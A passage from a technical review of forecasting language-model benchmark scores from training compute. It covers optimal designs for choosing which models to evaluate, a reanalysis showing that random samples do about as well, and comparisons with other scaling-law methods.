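Scores at 10²¹ FLOPs mostly determine the floor, and scores at 10²⁵ mostly determine the ceiling, y₀ + L. The curve's rise between them depends on scores from the middle of the range. Evaluating a thousand models at a single compute level would determine the curve's height there but not its shape, because many S-curves pass through any one point.

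The information matrix combines the gradients of all the models in a chosen set S:

M(S) = sum of j(zᵢ)j(zᵢ)ᵀ over the models in S

Each term is a four-by-four table of products of the gradient's entries. The inverse of M(S) approximates the variances and covariances of the four parameter estimates, up to a constant factor. The variance of the curve's height at z, called the predictive variance, is then

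v(z) = j(z)ᵀ M(S)⁻¹ j(z)

Suppose a researcher can test 100 models and the invented boundary is correct. With 25 models at each of 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, v at 10²⁵ is 0.54. With 20 models at each of those levels and 20 at 10²⁵, v is 0.047, less than a tenth as large. Without any models at 10²⁵, the ceiling has to be estimated from the rising part of the curve.

An I-optimal design is the set of models that minimises the average of v over the range of interest (the I stands for "integrated"). Zhang and colleagues divide the log-compute range into bins and average v over the bin midpoints. *Optimal designs for quantile regression models* (Dette and Trampisch, 2011) uses D-optimal designs, which minimise the joint uncertainty in the parameters. I-optimality suits a capability boundary better because developers need to know the height of the curve, not its parameters.

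A design that minimises v alone can concentrate on a few compute levels, since four levels are enough to determine four parameters. The researcher would then have little chance of noticing that the true boundary isn't S-shaped. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards spreading the models across bins, and look for the set that maximises

−(average of v over the bin midpoints) + μ × sum of log(n + ε) over the bins

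where n is the number of chosen models in a bin and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when a bin is empty. A bin's second model adds about 0.69 to the sum of logarithms, and its eleventh adds about 0.10. The released runs use μ = 0.001.

### Choosing models one at a time

There are far too many possible sets to compare them all, so the program builds one step by step:

1. Start with a few anchor models: the ones with the least and the most compute, and up to two near the middle of the climb. An initial fit supplies the parameter values for the gradients.
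2. For every other model that the remaining budget can cover, calculate how much it would improve the objective and divide the improvement by its parameter count.
3. Add the model with the largest improvement per parameter and subtract its cost from the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget can't cover any of the remaining models.

Inverting a new matrix for every candidate would be slow. But adding one model changes M by a single product jjᵀ, so a shortcut called a rank-one update is enough. If K is the current inverse and u is the candidate's gradient, the new inverse is

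K − (Ku)(Ku)ᵀ / (1 + uᵀKu)

The average predictive variance falls by (Ku)ᵀA(Ku) / (1 + uᵀKu), where A is the average of jjᵀ over the bin midpoints. The program can compute this reduction with a few dozen multiplications.

A greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next step, can miss the best overall set. The program can therefore finish by replacing chosen models with unchosen ones wherever that improves the objective. Zhang and colleagues found that these swaps help only modestly.

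The initial fit is unreliable because the gradients depend on the curve's parameters, which the researcher is still trying to estimate. If the fit uses only the anchors, it has at most four scores, far too few to locate a 0.98-quantile. Dette and Trampisch also calculate Bayesian designs, which average over plausible parameter values, and maximin designs, which guard against the least favourable values. Either would make the choice of models depend less on the initial fit.

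Dividing by parameter count also favors small models. A 70-billion-parameter model has to improve the objective 140 times as much as a half-billion-parameter model to rank equally. Since the models trained with the most compute are mostly large, the design could leave few observations at the top of the compute range, where a developer planning a bigger model needs them most.

The algorithm also can't distinguish between derivatives of the same base model, because they have the same log-compute and usually the same size. It can determine how many Llama-3-8B derivatives to test, but not which ones. If the program takes them in table order and that order is related to score or release date, the sample will be unrepresentative.

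### Scores near the boundary

The matrix M gives a model the same weight whether scores near the boundary are crowded or sparse at its compute level. A quantile is much easier to locate where they are crowded. Wang and Ma (2020), in *Optimal subsampling for quantile regression in big data*, give the standard formula for the variance of the estimated parameters in linear quantile regression with n observations:

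variance ≈ [τ(1 − τ)/n] × D⁻¹D₀D⁻¹

D₀ is the average of xxᵀ, where x lists an observation's predictors. D is the average of f(x)xxᵀ, where the density f(x) is the share of scores per unit of score at the quantile. For the S-shaped curve, the gradient j(z) replaces x. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a more general formula that includes the density in the same way.

If all the models have the same compute, the formula reduces to τ(1 − τ)/(nf²). Suppose there are 400 such models and 1% of scores lie within 0.01 of the boundary on either side. Then f = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the standard error of the boundary is √(0.98 × 0.02/400)/0.5 = 0.014. If only 0.25% of scores lie that close, the standard error is 0.056, and it would take 16 times as many models to bring it back to 0.014.

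When the density is the same at every compute level, D is f times D₀, and the variance is proportional to M⁻¹, as Zhang and colleagues assume. A constant density seems unlikely for MATH Level 5. Apart from the outlier Benchmaxx, no derivative of Llama-3.2-1B scored above 0.08, so the scores at that budget are tightly packed, whereas at 10²⁴ FLOPs the boundary is 0.33 above the median. A design that allowed for this difference in density would probably test more models at large budgets.

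No one knows the densities before testing the models. A researcher could test a pilot sample and estimate them from its scores, but Wang and Ma warn that such estimates are often infeasible. One of their methods avoids densities. It selects each observation with probability proportional to the length of x, multiplied by 1 − τ if the observation lies below the curve and by τ if it lies above. At τ = 0.98, a model above the curve would be 49 times as likely to be chosen as one below it with the same x. This saves computing time when the scores are already available, but a researcher can't use it to choose which models to test.

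### How close the smaller samples come

Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to the chosen models from each of the first three periods and tested them on the next period. The error fell quickly as the budget grew and levelled off between 20% and 50%. They conclude that about 20% of the budget is enough to recover "near-full-data" boundaries, which they don't define with a number, and that 5% is enough for GPQA and MuSR.

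*A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers*, the reanalysis's page on this claim, measures the average vertical distance between each curve fitted to a designed sample and the curve fitted to all the period's models. It also gives this distance for random samples of models with the same total cost. Each cell in the table shows the distance for the designed sample, then for the random samples.

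| Benchmark | 5% of budget | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.081 / 0.044 | 0.047 / 0.034 | 0.029 / 0.051 | 0.014 / 0.018 |
| BBH | 0.057 / 0.026 | 0.032 / 0.014 | 0.021 / 0.009 | 0.014 / 0.009 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.047 / 0.056 | 0.042 / 0.042 | 0.044 / 0.017 | 0.027 / 0.014 |
| GPQA | 0.011 / 0.012 | 0.012 / 0.011 | 0.008 / 0.004 | 0.007 / 0.003 |
| MuSR | 0.024 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.009 | 0.012 / 0.012 | 0.005 / 0.005 |
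| MMLU-Pro | 0.051 / 0.027 | 0.031 / 0.020 | 0.015 / 0.017 | 0.012 / 0.007 |
| Average | 0.045 / 0.031 | 0.032 / 0.022 | 0.022 / 0.018 | 0.013 / 0.009 |

An average error of 0.022 with a fifth of the full evaluation budget is a good tradeoff if the aim is a rough boundary. It is less suitable for estimating the compute needed to reach a target score, since an error of 0.02 on BBH can change that estimate by a factor of 1.8 or more. On MATH Level 5, increasing the budget from 5% to 20% brought almost no improvement.

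The designed samples' average error falls by about 30% each time the budget doubles, with no marked change at 20%. The reanalysis describes the error as falling steeply up to that budget and then flattening, but in its figures the error falls by 30% when the budget doubles from 5% to 10%, by 32% when it doubles again, and by 31% per doubling between 20% and 50%. Statistical errors usually shrink at about this rate, because halving them takes four times as many observations. Such a curve looks flatter at larger budgets when the horizontal axis shows equal steps in percentage points.

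The error on GPQA is low at the 5% budget partly because its scores span a narrow range. The error of 0.011 is about 4% of that range, while the error on IFEval at the 20% budget is 0.029, or about 3% of a much wider range. The 5% claim is harder to defend for MuSR, where the error of 0.024 is larger than the average error across all six benchmarks at 20%.

Zhang and colleagues also say that their smaller samples maintain comparable calibration. In the reanalysis, however, the average calibration error on the next period is 0.110 with 5% of the budget, 0.052 with 20% and 0.029 with all of it. On BBH, it is 0.062 with 20% and 0.016 with all of it. GPQA and MuSR are the only benchmarks where the error with 20% of the budget is close to the error with all of it, and on both benchmarks these errors are near 0.02, the error of any curve that lies above every model.

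Calibration errors well above 0.02 mean that the curves are too low at some compute levels. Small samples tend to cause this because they often miss the best models. If a researcher tests 20 randomly chosen models at one compute level, on average about 5% of all models at that level (1 in 21) will score higher than the best of the 20. A curve near the top of such a sample will therefore leave too many models above it.

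### The comparison with random choice

Random samples gave the smaller average error at all four budgets. They needed only 10% of the evaluation budget to match the designed samples' error of 0.0215 at 20%. Before rounding, the designed sample came closer to the full-data curve in 6 of the 24 comparisons in the table, tied in one and did worse in 17. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from fitting a curve with only four parameters, which doesn't need thousands of scores, rather than from how the algorithm chooses models.

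Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with random selection. Their lay summary for ICML credits "an efficient design algorithm" with the saving, and the page of the reanalysis has no reply from them. Designed samples can help in other settings. In *Optimal subsampling for functional quantile regression* (2022), they beat uniform random samples in numerical experiments where the predictors are whole curves.

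The evidence that random choice is better is also weak. The reanalysis uses only three random draws for each combination of benchmark, pair of periods and budget, so each random figure in the table is based on nine fits. On IFEval, the random samples' error rises from 0.034 to 0.051 when the budget doubles from 10% to 20%, which is probably noise. The 24 comparisons also share many models, and the anonymous author concludes only that the data do not establish an advantage for the design.

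The comparison may also favour random samples because it treats the full-data curve as correct. A popular base model strongly influences that curve, and a random sample roughly preserves its share of the models, while the design deliberately changes these proportions. If the true boundary isn't exactly S-shaped, the two samples will produce different curves even when both are large, and the random sample's curve will be closer to the full-data curve but not necessarily to the true boundary. Wang and Ma correct for unequal selection by dividing each observation's loss by its selection probability, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such correction.

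Testing both kinds of sample on the next period's models would avoid this problem, but the reanalysis gives those calibration errors only for the designed samples. Drawing several hundred random samples would also take little time, because the scores already exist and each fit is quick. For a new benchmark, it would be sensible for now to divide the models into compute bins and pick at random within each one, reserving enough of the budget for the largest models. This would spread the sample across the compute range without relying on a provisional curve.

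## Frontier models, larger budgets and other forecasting methods

The leaderboard excluded closed models, so it left out many of the expensive training runs that people most want to forecast. To cover some of these, Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of boundary to public test results for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The compute figures for many of these models are outsiders' estimates.

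The boundary clearly rises with compute on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME competition.

The GPQA result suggests that the link between compute and top scores isn't limited to open models and the people who fine-tune them. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is smaller than the leaderboard's, so a few record-holding models could determine the curve.

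Compute may still help with mathematics despite the flat results. Small models can now score close to the maximum on MATH Level 5, which leaves larger ones little room to do better. Reasoning training could also hide the effect of compute, because a smaller model trained to reason at length can beat a larger one without that training.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give some support to the second explanation in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which left out reasoning models. They analysed models released between late 2022 and early 2025. On MATH Level 5, they attributed 75% of the top model's performance to compute in their first period and 73% in their last. The two studies also differ in their models and methods, so comparing them can't show why the frontier boundary is flat.

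### Compute that outsiders can't see

Companies rarely publish the parameter and token counts of closed models. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai because they knew of no other source, and they warn that the figures are very uncertain. In the text, Zhang and colleagues credit their frontier data to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, but in the caption to their plots they credit LifeArchitect.ai and the testing company Artificial Analysis.

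Errors in compute estimates particularly distort an upper boundary. Suppose the true boundary rises by 0.10 for each tenfold increase in compute, and one model's compute is estimated at a third of its true value. The model is then plotted 0.48 too far left on the log10 compute axis, where the boundary is 0.048 lower. A model exactly on the boundary would therefore appear almost five percentage points above it.

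A compute estimate that is three times too high moves a model below the curve, where the pinball loss gives it little weight. Models with underestimated compute influence the fit most, so the two kinds of error don't cancel and the boundary tends to be too high.

Even accurate figures for pre-training compute would leave out much of what separates recent models. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. If so, ranking the two models by training compute would reverse their order in ability.

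Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time can raise scores without changing z. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. When they included the ten models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it remained the largest factor.

Answer-time compute could have an axis of its own. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this with programming problems. They gave each model k attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. They then fitted the solved share, Q, as

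log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

where C is training compute. The last term allows extra attempts to help more when the model has more training compute, as they observed on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They fitted the formula to budgets below 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and at most 32 attempts. On the remaining results, its average error was 0.028.

This is a promising way to include both kinds of compute in one forecast, but it applies to repeated attempts that a program can check. A model that writes one long chain of reasoning uses its compute differently, so the formula would need a separate test for such models.

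### Larger budgets

The tests over time covered only interpolation, which means reading the curve between compute budgets already in the data. Zhang and colleagues didn't test extrapolation, which a developer needs to forecast scores for a model trained with more compute than any in the data.

Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOPs, about 400 times the largest budget in the usable leaderboard data. The two invented S-curves that agreed to within 0.02 up to 10^24 FLOPs would be 0.27 apart at GPT-4.5's budget.

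The slope also appears to change with scale in real scores. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into two halves by compute, rescaled their MMLU-Pro scores so that guessing earned zero, and fitted the logit of the rescaled scores as a straight line in log-compute within each half. The fitted logit rose by 1.10 per tenfold increase in compute in the lower-compute half and by 0.47 in the higher-compute half. For a model with a rescaled score of 0.50, the predicted score after a tenfold increase is 0.75 with the first slope and 0.61 with the second.

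Extending the trend of the smaller models would therefore have greatly overestimated the scores of the larger ones. Some of the difference may come from guesses of the training compute of closed models, most of which are large, since random errors in compute flatten a fitted line.

The released leaderboard data would allow a modest test of extrapolation. A researcher could fit a boundary only to models below about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs and compare its score at 10²⁴ FLOPs with that of a boundary fitted to all models from the same period. Using one period would keep new training methods from affecting the result.

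### Small runs with a single recipe

A developer who controls the training recipe can test extrapolation more directly, by training a series of small models and predicting how the next size up will score. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple did this with 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. In the main experiments, they trained on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and they scored the models on twelve benchmarks.

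With 20 training tokens per parameter, they found that a simple law describes accuracy, Q:

−log Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, Q is again the score after rescaling for guessing. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by the same factor. With an illustrative α of 0.15, that factor is 0.71, so a Q of 0.50 would rise to 0.61 after one tenfold increase, 0.71 after two and 0.78 after three.

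The law has only two adjustable numbers because it assumes that accuracy eventually reaches 1. This avoids having to estimate a ceiling from data that stop below it, but the assumption is wrong if a benchmark has faulty answers. The researchers also give a version with a lower ceiling for such cases.

They fitted the law to budgets up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted scores at budgets up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 0.020, ranging from 0.005 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 0.056 on GSM8K. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a slightly larger average error of 0.025.

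Krajewski and colleagues also compared their law with two-stage methods, which first predict how much probability the model will assign to correct answers and then convert that prediction into accuracy. The two-stage methods had average errors of 0.044 and 0.047, compared with 0.015 for the direct law. The researchers think errors in the first stage grow in the second.

These are good results for extrapolation, but they cover only a factor of 6.7, or 0.83 on the log scale. The largest budget in the test was about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, one twenty-fifth of the developer's 10²⁴. The law also fails at the low end, where models do little better than guessing. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance because those scores were too noisy.

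The constants are specific to one training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web pages, instead of their own mixture, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. The researchers tested only pre-trained models and caution that instruction tuning or preference training could change the relationship.

### Why many benchmarks resist prediction

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are much less optimistic about such forecasts. They re-examined published results on 46 tasks and asked whether scores followed the form

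y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse as the models improved at prediction, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

The trend could also depend on choices that seem harmless. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models pre-trained on one collection of web text looked better than models pre-trained on another when the researchers measured how well the models predicted web pages, but worse when they measured how well the models predicted computer code. On CommonsenseQA, one research group's models showed a clean trend and another's didn't, partly because the two groups used different numbers of answer options.

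The 39% figure doesn't mean that a capability boundary would fail on the other 61% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues predicted base models' scores from loss, whereas a boundary predicts the best post-trained models' scores from compute. They also count sudden, S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but a sigmoid boundary can fit it well once the data include the rise.

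Their objection is much stronger against extending a boundary beyond its data. If scores have barely started to rise, results from models on the flat part of the curve give little indication of when the steep part will begin. A narrow range of models can also hide a trend. One group's models showed no improvement on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the models' narrow range of losses.

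Differences in pre-training data could largely explain the contrast between the success of Apple's experiment and the failures in this survey. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stay the same, even when developers change the model's size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A developer can keep the data fixed across a series of small runs, but the leaderboard includes models from several companies, trained on different data, so its compute trend is harder to trust at a new budget.

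### Predicting one score from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to combine models from different companies without treating their compute as equivalent. They assume that each model has a few underlying abilities, S, that determine its scores on many tests. Companies differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities, but the relation between the abilities and a harder task is the same for everyone:

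S ≈ θ·log C + ν

E ≈ h·σ(β·S + α)

E is the error rate on the harder task, and h is a scale between 0.8 and 1. Each model family, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, has its own θ and ν, and all families share h, α and β.

The abilities were estimated by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. The first three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

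Ruan and colleagues found that the second and third components also generally varied linearly with log-compute within a family. Zhang and colleagues found that the boundaries of those components were nearly flat on the leaderboard. Both results may hold, because families start from different levels and can have different slopes, so a trend within each family may disappear when one curve covers them all. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues looked at base models in their earlier study.

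The main test used 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of Llama-2-7B, to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where previous work had reported that ability appears suddenly as models grow. Predictions from the underlying abilities were accurate, but predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because some model families gain more ability than others from the same amount of compute.

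The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024, before the models for a second test existed. By September they had 20 new models, including Llama-3.1-405B, which was trained with more than 400 times the compute of Llama-2-7B, and the predictions held up well. This test was more demanding than any that Zhang and colleagues ran, because the formulas were public in advance and the new models went so far beyond the old ones.

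The poor results for compute are a reason to worry about extrapolating a boundary. A boundary is partly protected because it follows the best models at each budget instead of averaging efficient and inefficient families, but its slope still depends on which families happen to be best at small and large budgets.

This method can predict a model's score on a new test only if the model already has scores on the standard tests. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model could extrapolate its abilities from smaller models in the same family, but that adds another source of error.

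The method suits closed models because it needs no compute figures once the standard benchmark scores are public. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They also forecast how much stronger models' GSM8K scores would improve with written reasoning, and with sampling several chains of reasoning and combining their answers. The benefit of written reasoning grew considerably as models improved, while the benefit of combining answers showed a weaker trend.

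Choosing which models to evaluate also worked better here than it did for capability boundaries. A subset of 12 of the 47 models, selected to minimise the average prediction variance, largely reproduced the full results and clearly beat random selection. The selection criterion is close to the one used for boundaries, but it selects whole families using three ability measures, whereas the boundary design can distinguish most models only by compute.

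### What compute leaves unexplained

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) asked how much a forecast improves if it includes details of pre-training. They recorded the architecture and data of 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They then trained sets of decision trees to predict benchmark scores, first from parameter and token counts alone, then with the other details added.

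| Benchmark | Average error from size and tokens (percentage points) | Average error with other details added |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 3.97 | 3.54 |

Across all the tests, the added details cut the error by 3% to 28%. This improvement is useful but modest, so parameter and token counts already contain most of the information this method can extract.

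Models with more code in their training data did better at programming but worse on several language tests, and a share of 15–25% code seemed a reasonable compromise. The researchers checked this by training small models with 460 million parameters, and the results largely agreed.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions by repeatedly holding out a third of the models. If a held-out model had close relatives among the other two-thirds, predicting its score was easier than predicting the score of a model from a new company. Decision trees also can't extend a trend beyond the range of their data, and the researchers say their method isn't meant for extrapolation. It can help a developer choose a data mixture, but it can't predict what a model would score with ten times the largest compute budget in the data.

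Mertens and colleagues instead included the company that made each model and the period of its release. For 809 models, they fitted

logit(score) = β₀ + β·log C + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain. On MMLU-Pro, a tenfold increase in compute raised the logit by 0.79. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects for 14%, while almost half remained unexplained.

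They express these effects as multiples of compute. Among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for release period, the 90th-percentile model used compute 41 times as efficiently as the 10th-percentile model. At a slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that is a difference of 1.27 logits, enough to separate a rescaled score of 0.35 from one of 0.65. A forecast of the average score is therefore a poor guide to what a good team could achieve.

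The period effects help explain why the MMLU-Pro boundary looked so stable. At equal compute, models released from October 2023 to June 2024 scored 0.70 logits higher than earlier models. Models from July 2024 to March 2025 scored 0.69 logits higher than that same early group, so the average had stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues put all models released up to June 2024 in their first period, so their tests over time began after this rise.

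The standard errors of these two effects are 0.18 and 0.13, so some later progress is possible, and average and top scores can change separately. Still, the agreement makes a real pause on MMLU-Pro more believable. It also suggests that the boundary was stable for nine months, after an earlier period when average scores at a fixed budget rose considerably.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compare Llama-2-70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The rescaled MMLU-Pro score rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a gain of 2.5 logits. Compute contributed 2.9 logits, general technical progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, so GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

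That calculation depends heavily on the estimate of 10^27.6 FLOPs for GPT-4.5. If the estimate is ten times too high and the slope stays the same, compute contributes 2.1 logits instead of 2.9, and the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. The researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from LifeArchitect.ai, and compute remained the main factor.

The regression explains past scores, and its main results don't test forecasts for later models. Forecasting with it would require guessing the next period effect, and the jump followed by a pause on MMLU-Pro shows how difficult that would be.

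### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what a forecaster has to know beforehand.

| Method | Information needed | What it estimates | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Pre-training compute | A score near the top of post-trained models | Next period's models, at familiar budgets |
| One-recipe law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute and a series of small runs | A base model's score | Budgets up to 6.7 times larger |
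| Loss-based law (Lourie and colleagues) | Loss on held-out text | A base model's score | Predictable trend on 18 of 46 tasks |
| Observational law (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores on standard benchmarks | A score on a harder task | 30 larger models and 20 later ones |
| Design-choice regression (Liu and colleagues) | Size, tokens, data and architecture | A base model's score | Held-out models of similar sizes |
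| Developer and date regression (Mertens and colleagues) | Compute, developer and release period | The average score and what contributed to it | Fit to past models |

The boundary and the one-recipe law are the most direct alternatives to each other on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, where base models already score close to the boundary. A developer who can afford small runs should prefer the one-recipe law there, if it works on the benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues didn't test it on any of the six leaderboard benchmarks, and on a test as hard as MMLU-Pro, small models may score too close to chance to show a trend.

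On IFEval and MATH Level 5, post-training raises scores so much that a base model's score does not show what the model could achieve afterwards. The developer could use small runs to predict the base model's score and the boundary to judge how high post-training might raise it. Comparing the two would also be useful on MMLU-Pro, where good base models come close to the boundary. If small runs predicted a base score of 0.40 at 10²⁴ FLOPs, where the boundary is 0.56, the developer should probably improve the pre-training data before paying for the full run.

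Forecasters outside the company can't run its training recipe at a small scale, and they often have to guess its compute. Once the company publishes scores on standard benchmarks, they can use an observational law to predict results on harder tests without knowing the compute. Before that, a boundary may be the only one of these methods they can apply, and a tenfold error in the guessed compute would move the forecast one unit along the curve's log10 compute axis.
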